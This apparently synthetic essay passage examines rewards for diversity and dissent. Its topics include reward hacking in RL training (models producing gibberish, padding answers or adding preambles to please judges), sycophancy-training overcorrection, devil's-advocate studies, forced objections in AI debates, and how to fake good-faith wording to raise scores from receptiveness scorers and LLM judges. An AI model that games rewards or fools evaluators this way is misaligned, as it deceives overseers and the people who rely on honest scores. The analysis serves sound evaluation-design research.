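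Counting different words would have been no safer. When the researchers raised the setting for randomness in word choice from 0 to 2, one model's vocabulary grew about 36-fold, but the average distance in meaning between its conversations and their starting points fell from 0.15 to 0.02.

### Quality gates

A quality gate gives credit for being different only to answers that pass a separate test of quality. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) describes a gate whose pass mark depends on the question. Before training, the original model answers each question five times, and another AI model acts as judge and scores the answers. The pass mark is

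lowest score + α × (highest score − average score).

During training, the model answers each question in six numbered roles. An answer that passes earns a bonus for its distance from the nearest of the other five answers. If the scores run from 2 to 6 with an average of 4, and α is 0.5, the pass mark is 3.

For example, a useful answer might have quality 1 and distance 0.1, and gibberish might have quality −1 and distance 0.5. If w is 10, adding the two scores gives the useful answer 2 points and the gibberish 4. With a gate, the gibberish loses its bonus and scores −1.

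The researchers compared several rewards by training the same model on each. They measured accuracy on seven standard tests, which the model answered in its numbered roles. They measured diversity as the average distance between its answers to open-ended questions.

| Reward used in training | Accuracy | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Quality only | 61.8% | 0.131 |
| Diversity only | 10.7% | 0.993 |
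| Quality + 1 × diversity | 68.0% | 0.204 |
| Quality + 10 × diversity | 5.7% | 0.976 |
| Quality + 100 × diversity | 5.4% | 0.970 |
| Quality + 100 × diversity, with a gate | 71.6% | 0.257 |

The models with the highest diversity scores could hardly answer a question. The gated model stayed accurate at a weight of 100, which ruined the ungated model. Its diversity score was far lower than the ungated model's, but still about twice the original model's 0.132. Adding the scores with a weight of 1 also worked fairly well, so the gate's main advantage is that designers don't have to find a safe weight by trial and error.

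The failures were easy to miss. When the researchers asked questions in the ordinary way, without assigning the model a role, the model trained on diversity alone still got 61.1% right, down from 62.9% before training.

How well a gate works depends on its judge. The judge in this study scored long answers higher, and one of the trained models learned to open with needless preambles. Removing them raised its quality score on one test by about 20%. The researchers also needed separate penalties for excessive length and for switching languages.

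### Capped bonuses

Solati Dehkordi and Lampos also used a gate, withholding the diversity reward from stories that failed more than one of three basic quality checks. A story stuffed with names can pass such checks, so they also limited how many names could count. They calculated the average share by dividing the total by either the number of names in the story or u, the number of names the original model typically used, whichever was smaller. In the earlier example, if u is 2, the total for the story with ten names is still divided by 2, so the average share stays at 0.5 and the eight extra names don't increase the reward.

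With the cap, each group of stories contained 26 different names, close to the original 28, and the number of repeated names fell from 4.7 to 1.5. A softer penalty for using an unusual number of names worked less well, leaving the total at 49. When another version added up the overlaps instead of averaging them, the total fell to 21, probably because a story with fewer names has fewer chances to repeat one.

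The researchers also asked people to rate sets of five stories for diversity on a scale from 1 to 5. Their method scored 3.87. A rival method that produced slightly greater embedding distances scored 2.95, but its stories were much worse, which may have influenced the ratings.

### Credit only for correct answers

When answers can be checked, a diversity bonus can be limited to correct ones. *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared four ways of applying such a bonus on maths problems. When all answers or only wrong ones could earn it, answers became much longer and accuracy fell sharply. Adding a length penalty kept answers short but left accuracy poor. Giving the bonus only to correct answers avoided both problems. The GRPO arithmetic would suggest this result, since an unusual answer gains no advantage when every answer is wrong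 and none earns a bonus.

Hu and colleagues also present a theorem stating that their bonus, whatever its weight, does not change the model's best strategy. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because the bonus for a finished answer equals that answer's diversity score. If a correct answer earns 1 and the bonus is twice the diversity score, a wrong answer with a diversity of 0.9 earns 1.8, while a correct one with a diversity of 0.3 earns 1.6. The restriction of the bonus to correct answers is what prevents this.

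They also capped the bonus and reduced it as training went on. Their comparison did not vary either measure, so it cannot show whether the cap or the reduction helped. With all the safeguards in place, the best version averaged 43.1% on six maths tests, against 40.7% for a GRPO model without the bonus. On three broader tests, it averaged 58.8%, against 55.2%.

A bonus that checks only the final answer can still be gamed. The padded answers about the coins and Bobby's breaks were correct, so they would have qualified. Chen and colleagues found that the padding did not occur when a judge model scored the whole response, including any text after the solution. Even then, when they gave diversity much more weight in a model that follows general instructions, its average quality score fell from 6.56 to 3.44.

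### Models trained to disagree with users

Some training rewards a model for differing from the user instead of from other answers. This is meant to reduce sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. One method is to fine-tune a model (train it further) on examples in which the user makes a false claim and the preferred reply disagrees. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (Beigi, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports that models trained this way often overcorrect and start to reject correct statements from users, ignore valid feedback and defend their own mistakes.

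One-sided examples could easily produce this result. If the user is wrong in every example, a model that always disagrees scores 100% without checking anything, while a model that checks the facts and is right 80% of the time scores lower. Making the user right in half the examples removes the reward for disagreement itself. Always disagreeing and always agreeing then both score 50%, so checking the facts becomes the better strategy.

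Balance alone does not teach a model how far to trust a user. Suppose a model is 70% sure that the answer is A rather than B, and a user says it is B. If such users are right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent of the model's, the odds on A become

(0.7 / 0.3) × (0.2 / 0.8) ≈ 0.58.

The model should now give A a 37% chance and change its answer. If users are right only 60% of the time, A still has a 61% chance and the model should keep its answer. A model trained never to change its answer under pressure would get the first case wrong. A model trained on evenly balanced examples might too, because in those examples a user's objection alone doesn't indicate whether the answer is wrong. It would need reasons, or evidence of the user's reliability, to tell good corrections from bad ones.

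Beigi and colleagues reward sound reasoning instead of disagreement. Their method gives a model credit for a correct final answer and for each step of reasoning that reduces uncertainty about the answer. They report gains in truthfulness of 31.9% to 46.4%. But they define the problem through two situations in which the user is mistaken, either challenging a correct answer or including an error in the question. A model that never changed its answer would handle every case of the first kind perfectly, so success there is not evidence that a model would accept a valid correction.

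## Whether disagreement made for reward improves decisions

If insincere dissent helped groups as much as sincere dissent, institutions could ignore much of the gaming described so far, because people who disagree to earn a premium would still make everyone else think harder. The closest experimental test uses devil's advocates, who are asked to argue against a group's preferred option. They respond to a request instead of a payment, but like people who dissent for a premium, they may not believe what they say.

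### Sincere dissenters and devil's advocates

The social psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues published two experiments on this in 2001, which she describes in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). In the earlier one, groups of four people sat behind partitions and discussed by computer how much compensation an accident victim should receive for pain and suffering. They could choose from eight bands, ranging from under $75,000 to over $525,000, and every participant favoured less than $150,000.

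The researchers wrote all the messages in advance. Each participant saw two other members agree with her. A third member either agreed too, argued for high compensation as her own opinion, or argued for it because the experimenter had asked her to play devil's advocate. The arguments for high compensation were identical in both versions.

Participants then listed their thoughts about the case. Those who faced an apparently sincere dissenter listed the most thoughts of their own, rather than paraphrases of what they had read, and considered both sides. Those who faced a devil's advocate listed more thoughts in support of their original position. Assigned dissent is meant to make people question their first view, but here it seems to have led them to bolster it.

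Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, tested whether it would help if the group knew what a devil's advocate really thought. Groups of four discussed a management problem for eight rounds while an accomplice typed the same scripted objections in every condition. She appeared as either a sincere dissenter or a devil's advocate. When she appeared as a devil's advocate, the group either learned nothing about her own view, learned that she disagreed with her script, or learned that she agreed with it.

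Participants proposed more solutions, and more creative ones, only after dissent that seemed sincere. Even when everyone knew that the advocate believed her arguments, they lost their effect because the experimenter had asked her to make them. Nemeth suggests that people engage less with a role-player because they cannot persuade her to change her position. Nemeth's account gives neither sample sizes nor the size of the differences, so it is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

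In both experiments the "sincere" dissenter was also following a script, so only the participants' belief about her sincerity differed. Someone who manufactures dissent and hides the motive might therefore stimulate a group as much as a sincere dissenter who makes the same arguments. A publicly known reward could weaken even sincere objections, because listeners could attribute them to the reward, much as they discounted the advocate who believed her script. Nemeth and her co-workers did not test this, since none of their dissenters earned anything by dissenting.

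### Real differences of opinion

Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002), in *Productive conflict in group decision making*, used real disagreement instead of scripts. They asked 201 employees and managers which option they preferred in a decision, then put them into groups of three. In some groups all three members preferred the same option, and in others one member preferred a different option from the other two. Some groups of each kind also used a devil's advocate.

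Groups that favour an option tend to look for information that supports it. Real differences of opinion did more to prevent this than devil's advocacy did, and members' confidence was an important reason. The comparison covers how groups searched for information, not whether they decided well.

A later experiment by Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (2006), measured decisions by giving 135 groups of three a choice between four job candidates. Members could identify the best candidate only by pooling what they knew. Groups that began by agreeing on a wrong candidate hardly ever found the right one. Groups that began with a disagreement succeeded significantly more often, even when nobody had initially favoured the right candidate, and more often still when someone had. The disagreement helped mainly by making the discussion more intense.

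This shows that a sincere dissenter can be wrong and still useful. It is weak support for paying for dissent of any kind, because the members of these groups held information that the argument could bring out. Someone who hasn't read a grant proposal and objects to it for a reward has no such information to contribute, although the objection might still prompt others to share what they know.

Real disagreement does not always help either. Samba, Van Knippenberg and Miller (2018), in *The impact of strategic dissent on organizational outcomes*, combined data from 78 articles on disagreement about strategy among firms' top managers. They concluded that such disagreement harms firms on the whole, because it damages relationships and disrupts the exchange of information. Poor performance might also cause some of the disagreement, since managers of a struggling firm have more to disagree about.

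### When devil's advocacy helps

Devil's advocacy does better in older studies, largely because they compare it with agreement instead of sincere dissent. In *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making*, Schweiger and Sandberg (1989) found that groups using devil's advocacy made significantly better recommendations than their average member did alone, whereas groups that sought consensus did not. In *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects on face-to-face and computer-mediated group decision*, Valacich and Schwenk (1995) found that groups using devil's advocacy considered more alternatives and chose a better one than groups given an expert-based approach without built-in conflict. The devil's advocacy groups also did better than groups using dialectical inquiry, in which someone argues for a counter-plan as well as criticising the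 original. De Dreu and Weingart (2003) cite a 1990 review by Schwenk in which people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgments than people who were not.

Devil's advocacy can also help when team members hold different information. Waddell, Roberto and Yoon (2013), in *Uncovering hidden profiles*, gave each team member a clue that the others lacked. Teams with a devil's advocate made better decisions than teams that discussed the problem freely, but they also had more emotional conflict, which might make a good decision harder to carry out.

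These results are compatible with Nemeth's. Her experiments held the arguments constant, so an advocate could never raise a point that the sincere dissenter had missed. In a group that already agrees, an advocate may be the only person looking for weaknesses. An arithmetic error that the advocate finds in a budget is real whatever her motive. However, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2006) note that devil's advocacy also gives a discussion more structure, and this could account for some of the benefit.

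Assigned and sincere dissent can also work together. Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009), in *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, studied groups that repeatedly decided whether to keep funding a losing course of action. Groups that had real differences of opinion and also used a devil's advocate were less inclined to persist.

Results may be weak because advocates don't try very hard. Business Standard's *Book Extract* argues that an advocate, unlike a real dissenter, has little to gain from pressing the case, so the exercise can become a formality. A reward for dissent would give advocates a reason to try harder, but it would encourage forceful objections whether or not they were sound.

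Nemeth tells Schlitz in *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making* that after the investment firm Finchwood Capital has decided to buy a stock, its staff spend several days writing a case against the purchase and then answer questions about it. She considers this about as close to sincere dissent as a group can get without a real dissenter. Her description is not a test of the method, but it suggests rewarding the quality of the case instead of the fact of disagreement.

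### AI agents told to disagree

Developers can assign dissent to AI agents by changing their instructions. Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, gave debating models roles on an eight-point scale. At one end, a "troublemaker" reasons independently and is willing to disagree. At the other, a "peacemaker" seeks agreement even at the cost of accuracy. The models debated multiple-choice questions over five rounds. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, pairs of agents scored as follows:

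| Condition | Two copies of Qwen | Qwen and Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model, no debate | 85.50% | 85.50% |
| Debate without assigned roles | 83.62% | 81.00% |
| Debate with the best combination of roles | 83.87% | 82.06% |
| Debate with the worst combination of roles | 81.98% | 78.95% |

Two peacemakers gave the worst result for the Qwen pair, and two troublemakers gave the best result for the mixed pair. Making agents more willing to disagree therefore helped a little compared with an ordinary debate, but asking one model without any debate worked better. For the Qwen pair, the gain was two or three extra correct answers per thousand questions. Even these small gains may be overstated, because the researchers picked the best of 45 or 81 combinations after seeing the scores.

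Roles mattered more on MMLU Pro, a harder test of knowledge and reasoning, where the gap between the best and worst combinations of roles reached 5.9 percentage points. Yao and colleagues recommend mixing peacemakers and troublemakers, so that agents challenge one another but can still accept a better answer.

Changing the structure of the debate often helped more than changing how the agents behaved. Three copies of Qwen with no assigned roles scored 72.10% on MMLU Pro, compared with 66.46% for a single copy. On CommonsenseQA, adding a judge to the debate between Qwen and Llama raised accuracy from 81.00% to 86.49%.

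A troublemaker may still agree with a convincing argument, so these roles are only a rough model of manufactured dissent. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, came closer by forcing agents to object. Pairs of models from different developers debated 50 opinion questions from international surveys. At selected points, one agent received an instruction, hidden from the other, to oppose the main conclusion of the message it was answering.

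Qian compared 300 forced objections with the replies that the same agents had given at the same points without the instruction to object. The share of recipients that disagreed in return rose from 25.7% to 76.0%. Yet recipients changed their answer to the survey question in only 7.7% of cases, compared with 6.4% without the forced objection. If that difference is not due to chance, it took about 77 forced objections to produce one extra change of answer.

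The objections did affect one of the two models whose answer probabilities Qian could inspect. On a scale from 1 to 7, its support for its own earlier statement was 6.76 after neutral filler text, 6.26 after an ordinary reply and 5.54 after a forced objection. The model gave up some of its reasoning but usually kept its answer. Because the questions had no correct answers, the experiment cannot show whether the few changed answers were improvements.

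Qian suggests that debate changes little when all the agents have the same information, and recommends giving them different information or tools. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (Wu, Li and Li, 2025) supports this with results on logic puzzles, where success depended mainly on how well the individual models reasoned and how much they differed from one another. Changing the order of discussion or showing agents one another's confidence brought limited gains.

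### Misleading objections and empty ones

Objections invented to earn a reward can mislead a group into abandoning a good decision. Even when they persuade nobody, they take up time.

To see when misleading objections outweigh useful ones, suppose a panel's first decision is right with probability p. An objection reverses a wrong decision with probability h and a right one with probability m. If someone objects to every decision, the panel's accuracy changes by

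(1 − p)h − pm.

If h is 0.3 and m is 0.1, objections are three times as persuasive when the panel is wrong. A panel that starts out right half the time improves to 60%. A panel that starts out right 80% of the time falls to 78%, because it starts with many more right decisions that objections can overturn. This may help explain why dissent looks useful in experiments with scattered information, where groups that begin in agreement are nearly always wrong.

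Sincere dissenters have an advantage because they object only when they think the panel is wrong. Suppose they object to 60% of the panel's wrong decisions and 20% of its right ones, and are as persuasive as before. The panel that started at 80% accuracy now rises to 82%. An objection can be correct whatever its motive, but the motive affects which decisions people object to. A reward for dissent makes objections less selective by giving people a reason to object even when they think the panel is right.

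Misleading objections can also sway AI agents. Qian cites a 2023 study by Wang and colleagues in which models abandoned correct answers after a debate partner pushed back with invalid arguments.

Empty objections do damage by taking up time that could be spent on others. Suppose the grant panel has time to examine ten objections and receives ten sincere ones, two of which identify real flaws. It finds both flaws. If 30 empty objections arrive as well and the panel picks ten of the 40 at random, it will find half a flaw on average. If it instead reads the ten objections that score highest under the formula D, it will find neither flaw, because D ranks the empty objections above the sincere ones.

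## Copying the wording of good faith

A panel that gets more objections than it can read needs a quick way to choose among them, and civility is easy to check. An objector who grants that the other side has a point also seems more likely to be worth hearing than one who sneers. Good-faith mimicry exploits the panel's reliance on these signs, and its success depends on how the panel or its software recognises good faith in a text.

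### How a program scores good faith

The best-developed method comes from psychology. In *Conversational receptiveness*, Yeomans, Minson and colleagues (2020) study how people use language to show they are willing to engage thoughtfully with opposing views. A person can be receptive in this sense and still reject a view completely, as long as she shows that she has considered it.

The researchers let readers decide which wording counts as receptive. People wrote replies to someone who disagreed with them about either confrontations between police and minority suspects or how universities handle accusations of sexual assault. Raters who disagreed with the writer then judged how receptive each reply was, and the researchers trained a statistical model to predict those ratings from features of the wording. The first version was trained on 543 replies. *Conversational receptiveness transmits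 between parties and bridges ideological conflict* describes an updated version that used 2,860 replies and 5,454 raters.

In the updated model, agreement ("you are right") and acknowledgement ("I understand that") raise the score most, and hedges such as "perhaps" raise it a little. Negations and dismissive words such as "just" and "simply" lower it. Open statements of disagreement and explanatory words such as "because" also lower it, but only very slightly. Northwestern University's *Conversational Receptiveness*, a short public guide, accordingly advises people to limit "because" and "therefore". This is awkward for a dissent metric, which would slightly penalise people for disagreeing openly and for giving reasons.

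When the program compared two replies on the same side of the same issue, its choice of the more receptive one matched a rater's 60.7% of the time, where guessing would match 50%. Human raters agreed with one another 60.6% of the time. The program is therefore about as good as a person at this task, but neither is reliable on a single short text.

The score does predict how well people get on. Yeomans and colleagues found that discussion partners considered government executives with higher scores better teammates and advisers. The executives' ratings of their own receptiveness did not predict this. Wikipedia editors who wrote more receptive posts received fewer personal attacks from editors who disagreed with them. Writers who followed a "receptiveness recipe" based on the model were also more persuasive, which gives insincere writers a reason to learn the recipe. None of these results shows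 that receptive writers were more willing to change their minds or more often right.

### One weak objection, written twice

Suppose someone objects to a medical trial before the grant panel:

> This trial won't recruit enough patients. A similar trial in Norway failed to, so this one will fail too. The panel is simply wrong to consider it, and I disagree with funding it.

Here is the same objection with good-faith markers:

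> I understand why the panel likes this trial, and I agree that patients need better treatments. The strongest case for it is that nobody has tested this drug before. But I think it might not recruit enough patients, since a similar trial in Norway failed to. How do you see the recruitment plan?

The second version includes a steelmanning phrase, which introduces the opposing case in its strongest form. The hedges make the conclusion sound less certain, but the argument is the same in both versions. It is weak because it relies on one trial in another country and identifies no fault in the recruitment plan.

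If the panel's list contains "I understand why", "I agree that", "the strongest case for", "I think" and "might", the blunt version has no markers and the polite one has five. Under the panel's formula D, those five markers add 25 points.

A more sophisticated scorer would also prefer the polite version. Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026), in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, had a language model rate texts from 0 to 4 on ten features, then used the 2,860 human-rated replies to find a weight for each feature. Their score correlates with human ratings at 0.48, against 0.34 for software that counts words and phrases. The last two columns of this table contain plausible ratings for the two objections:

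| Feature | Weight per step | Blunt version | Polite version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedging | +0.107 | 0 | 3 |
| Stressing agreement | +0.117 | 0 | 2 |
| Acknowledging the other view | +0.130 | 0 | 3 |
| Positive reframing | +0.042 | 0 | 0 |
| Inviting the other person to explain | +0.179 | 0 | 2 |
| Negation | −0.103 | 2 | 0 |
| Dismissive "just" or "simply" | −0.118 | 2 | 0 |
| Open disagreement | −0.084 | 3 | 0 |
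| Hostility | −0.351 | 0 | 0 |
| Confrontational questions | −0.122 | 0 | 0 |
| Score, including a constant of −0.470 | | −1.16 | +0.83 |

The closing question adds 0.36, more than all the hedging. None of the ten features concerns evidence, so finding a second failed trial would not change either score.

### AI tools that add the markers

Untrained people are bad at copying the wording of good faith. According to teaching slides from Harvard Kennedy School, people told to sound more receptive become polite and formal instead of engaging with the other view. Because people didn't know the right cues, markers of good faith were once somewhat harder to game.

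A short lesson can teach people to use the wording of good faith. In one experiment in *Conversational receptiveness transmits between parties and bridges ideological conflict*, the researchers taught some writers four kinds of phrasing that signal receptiveness, with examples, and offered $50 prizes for the 20 most receptive messages. If scores are normally distributed, a random trained writer would outscore a random untrained one about 85% of the time. Political opponents also replied more receptively to the trained writers, though this gain was only about a seventh as large, so the wording had a real benefit even though the researchers had asked and paid for it.

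Language models can copy the wording of good faith without being taught it. In *Promoting Constructive Deliberation*, Kambhatla, Lease and Rajadesingan (2024) asked GPT-4 to rewrite about 2,000 short Reddit replies that disagreed with another user's comment. It rewrote them in six ways, such as adding hedges, thanks or common ground. Raters gave the rewrites an average of 1.60 on a scale from −3 to +3, where 0 meant no more receptive than the original. The originals ranged from mild to very toxic, and the more toxic ones gained more from rewriting. Automatic checks found that fewer than 3% of the rewrites contradicted the original reply.

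Isley and colleagues repeated the exercise with a 2026 model, GPT-5.6 Terra, on comments from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. All the comments said they had. The rewrites kept this verdict in 97.9% of cases and scored 1.50 standard deviations higher for receptiveness than the originals. If scores are normally distributed, that would lift an average comment above about 93% of the others. Later, 200 people compared a subset of the comments with their rewrites and rated the rewrites 1.50 points better on a seven-point scale. The rewrites in this subset were only 6.5 words longer on average.

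The wording therefore has value for readers, and a sincere dissenter has good reason to use it. But it reveals little about how the writer reached her view. Isley and colleagues show this by measuring deference separately. They gave a model the same dispute twice, once from the user's point of view and once as a neutral account, and checked whether it blamed the user less in the first case. Their deference score is

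1/2 + (share of cases shifted towards the user − share shifted away) / 2,

so 0.5 means no overall deference. When they simply told Claude Sonnet 5 to be more receptive, its score rose from 0.47 to 0.56. At 0.56, its judgments moved towards the user 12 percentage points more often than away. Gemini 3.7 Flash rose from 0.49 to 0.54.

The researchers then had each model reach its judgment before revising the wording. Receptiveness rose by 1.4 standard deviations for Claude and 2.1 for Gemini, while deference stayed at 0.48 and 0.50. This method can help developers who want candid but considerate models, but mimics can also use it by fixing their objection in advance and adding the signs of an open mind at the end.

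Markers are no better as evidence of what a model believes. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) reviews earlier research in which models' hedges did not reliably match their internal confidence. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026) found that ChatGPT made replies in political discussions less hostile but more polarised in content, so the calmer tone was not a sign of moderation.

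### Which wording pays depends on the scorer

Someone copying the wording of good faith also has to know what the scorer rewards. Many institutions now use a language model as a judge, and a model judging answer quality can score hedged wording quite differently from one judging receptiveness.

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested this by adding phrases such as "I'm not sure" to answers without changing their content. The small model Llama-3-8B accepted 95.0% of a set of correct answers without hedges but only 47.8% with them. It also rejected more of the wrong answers when they were hedged, so it was marking down hedged answers whether or not they were right. The larger Llama-3-70B's acceptance rate for correct answers fell only from 94.8% to 91.8%, and human judges were unaffected. These are old models, and the pattern suggests that stronger judges may have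 less of this bias.

Two studies from 2026 are more recent, although the judges they tested date from 2024 and 2025. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) added irrelevant cues to answers that seven models rated out of 10. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) showed five models pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and one in markdown, which adds headings, bullet points and bold type.

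| Judge | Change to the text | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Seven models (Xu and colleagues) | Unfavourable cues | −0.36 to −0.94 points out of 10 |
| The same seven | Favourable cues, leaving out two kinds that backfired | +0.02 to +0.24 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B (Xu and colleagues) | A claim that the answer has been carefully revised | +0.78 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | A note that 92% of reviewers found the answer helpful | −0.46 points |
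| Five models (Soumik) | Markdown instead of plain prose | Markdown's lead over prose: 10 to 76 percentage points |

Avoiding bad cues helped more than adding good ones. The claim of careful revision was the exception, and it is also the easiest cue to fake because it takes only one sentence. The note about satisfied reviewers backfired, so inventing supporters to impress an AI judge may be less effective than inventing none.

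Two human annotators chose the markdown version 57% of the time on average, while four of the five models chose it 73% to 97% of the time on the same pairs. A panel that uses one of these four models to sort objections would favour those formatted in markdown, a preference its own members barely share.

Tone also matters when the reader is an AI agent. *Polarization Dynamics under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-based Online Social Networks* (2026) describes a simulated social network in which agents read a post in favour of remote work. Agents who disagreed moved 0.23 towards the writer's opinion on average, but only 0.06 when the same post ended with a sentence dismissing anyone who thought otherwise.

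A mimic can adjust for these differences by testing drafts. R Documentation's *Conversational Receptiveness* describes a public version of the receptiveness scorer that rates new text with a single command. Keeping the scorer secret would slow the mimic down, but anyone who can submit several objections and see how they rank can still learn which wording ranks well.

### When a marker stops being a signal

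Economists have a standard account of when a visible act reveals something hidden, which Michael Spence set out in 1973 using education and job applicants. Applied to objections, a marker separates sincere from insincere speakers only if

cost to the sincere ≤ reward < cost to the insincere.

Suppose anyone would spend up to 30 minutes to have an objection read. A sincere dissenter has already studied the other side's case, so she can acknowledge it properly in 10 minutes. Someone who hasn't studied it would need an hour. Only the sincere dissenter writes the acknowledgement, so the panel can use it to tell the two apart. If an AI tool can draft it in one minute, both include it and the panel loses that evidence.

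The marker can also fail without AI if the reward is too high. If the panel makes a good ranking worth 90 minutes, it becomes worthwhile to spend an hour faking the marker. A panel that gives a marker more weight because it has been informative can therefore make it uninformative.

An example with 50 sincere and 50 insincere objectors shows how much the panel loses. At first, 40 of the sincere objectors and 5 of the insincere ones use markers, so 89% of objections with markers are sincere. After AI tools arrive, 49 of the insincere objectors use markers, while the number of sincere objectors who use them stays at 40. The sincere share of objections with markers falls to 45%, slightly below the 50% in the whole group. The metric ranks the 11 objections without markers last, although 10 of them are sincere.

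The argument doesn't apply when speakers want the same thing as their listeners. A colleague who only wants the panel to choose well has no reason to fake an acknowledgement, so it can be informative even if it takes no effort to make. A dissent metric makes such acknowledgements less trustworthy, because it gives people a separate reason to appear open-minded.

Job applications provide the best measurements of what happens when writing takes little effort. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) found that before language models, employers on the freelance site Freelancer.com were willing to pay considerably more for workers whose applications were tailored to the job, but afterwards they were not. Using a model of the market, the paper estimates that if written applications carried no information about ability, employers would hire workers in the top fifth for ability 19% less often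 and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often.

In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) studied the introduction of an AI cover-letter tool on an online labour platform. Workers with access to it wrote letters that matched the job posts more closely and got more callbacks. But the correlation between a close match and a callback fell by 51%, and employers relied more on workers' past jobs, which are harder to produce on demand than a letter. Cover letters signal ability rather than good faith, so the numbers don't carry over to objections, but the mechanism is the same.

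### When a score produces effort instead of faking

A designer might accept that people will chase the score and try to make real effort the best way to raise it. Computer scientists study such problems as strategic classification. *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2019) works out when a designer can succeed. In its model, a person divides limited effort among several activities, some useful and some not, and each activity raises one or more features the evaluator can see.

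Suppose the panel scores objectors on their good-faith markers and on how accurately they restate the case for the proposal. An hour of reading the proposal raises an objector's marker score by 4 and restatement score by 6. An hour of pasting in good-faith phrases raises the marker score by 10, and an hour of copying other people's summaries raises the restatement score by 8.

If the panel scores markers alone, pasting always wins, by 10 to 4. If it scores both, it can weight markers by 1/10 and restatement by 1/8. An hour of either kind of faking then earns 1 point, while an hour of reading earns 4/10 + 6/8 = 1.15. In this example, weights that favour reading over both kinds of faking exist only when

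4/10 + 6/8 > 1.

Now suppose AI tools let a person paste 100 points' worth of markers or copy 50 points' worth of summaries in an hour. The sum falls to 4/100 + 6/50 = 0.16, and no choice of weights makes reading the best strategy. AI also helps honest readers, but they would have to read more than six times as fast before any choice of weights could make reading the best strategy again.

Kleinberg and Raghavan show that a score can induce a given kind of effort only if no easier activity produces features at least as good. If some reasonable scoring rule can induce that effort, a simple weighted sum can too. A panel whose sum favours faking therefore has to measure something else, because a cleverer formula for the same features won't fix the problem.

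### Polite persistence on Wikipedia

People argued politely in bad faith long before AI could do it for them. Wikipedia's editors call one form of this "civil POV pushing" (POV stands for point of view). An editor who does this steadily tries to tilt articles towards one side while staying courteous. They typically focus on a single subject, give marginal sources too much weight and reopen questions that other editors thought they had settled.

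Wikipedia is vulnerable to this partly because its conduct rules are easier to enforce than its neutrality rules. An insult is visible in a single comment, but showing that an article has become slanted may require hours with the sources. The site's Arbitration Committee, which settles the most serious disputes, judges editors' behaviour and generally does not decide what articles should say. If an advocate spends ten minutes writing a courteous argument that takes a specialist half an hour to check, twelve rounds take the advocate two hours and the specialist six. The specialist may give up, or lose her temper and break the conduct rules herself.

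Receptive Wikipedia editors drew fewer personal attacks, which is good for the site when those editors are sincere but would also help a civil POV pusher to stay. Such an editor can be recognized by the pattern of their edits over months, so Wikipedia's administrators can ban people from a topic for persistent one-sided editing even when every comment is civil. An AI system could keep up the same campaign without tiring, and could spread it over enough accounts that no single account's record looked one-sided.

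### Harder tests

In 2011 the economist Bryan Caplan proposed an "ideological Turing test". Someone who rejects a view writes a defence of it, and judges who hold the view try to tell this defence from those written by real believers. Outsiders pass if the judges accept their defences about as often as the genuine ones, for example 60% of the time for both. Passing the test is harder than adding "I see your point", because the writer has to understand the opposing view.

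Passing a written version of Caplan's test no longer shows that a person understands the opposing view if she can use AI. In *Out of One, Many* (2023), Argyle and colleagues asked GPT-3 to list words that members of each party would use to describe Democrats and Republicans. Readers judged 61.2% of GPT-3's lists to be written by humans, compared with 61.7% of the lists that humans wrote. These were short lists rather than arguments, but GPT-3 dates from 2020 and is far weaker than current models. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Tessler and colleagues had an AI system write statements summarising the shared views of groups that disagreed about politics. Group members preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. Current models will probably pass a written version of Caplan's test on most familiar views.

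A supervised test without AI would still show whether a person understands the other side, but not whether she is open to it. A civil POV pusher who has argued with the same opponents for years might pass easily, while a newcomer with a sincere and correct objection might fail.

**Live questioning.** Follow-up questions expose someone who has submitted an argument she doesn't understand. A panel member could ask the objector to the medical trial how the Norwegian trial recruited its patients and whether this one plans to do the same. But if the questions arrive as text, the objector can pass them to an AI model, or even have it take her place. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), participants chatted by text for five minutes with both a person and a model, then said which was human. They chose GPT-4.5 73% of the time when it was told to play a human character.

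Questioning people in person takes up everyone's time, but it prevents this and may also reveal more about their attitude. *Spoken disagreement is more constructive than written disagreement* suggests that speakers may convey receptiveness through how they sound as well as what they say. But a well-prepared person who objects only for the reward can still answer every question correctly.

**Naming what would change one's mind.** An objector can state in advance what evidence would make her withdraw her objection. For the medical trial, this might be a pilot study that recruits 30 patients in three months. Such a statement is as easy to write as a hedge, so the test works only if the panel checks what happens and the result has consequences.

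Suppose the objector forfeits 100 points of credit if the pilot succeeds, and the panel puts the chance of success at 40%. Someone with no real view has no reason to disagree with that estimate, so they expect to lose 40 points. A sincere dissenter who puts the chance at only 10% expects to lose 10. A reward of 25 points for making the commitment is therefore worthwhile only for the sincere dissenter. This restores the difference in expected losses that the signalling argument requires, and AI writing tools don't remove it, because it comes from what the two people believe.

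The panel has to approve the condition, because someone faking an objection would otherwise name an event with a 2% chance and expect to lose only 2 points. Objections about values may have no suitable condition. The method identifies people who believe their objections, but the panel has to judge separately whether those objections are any good.

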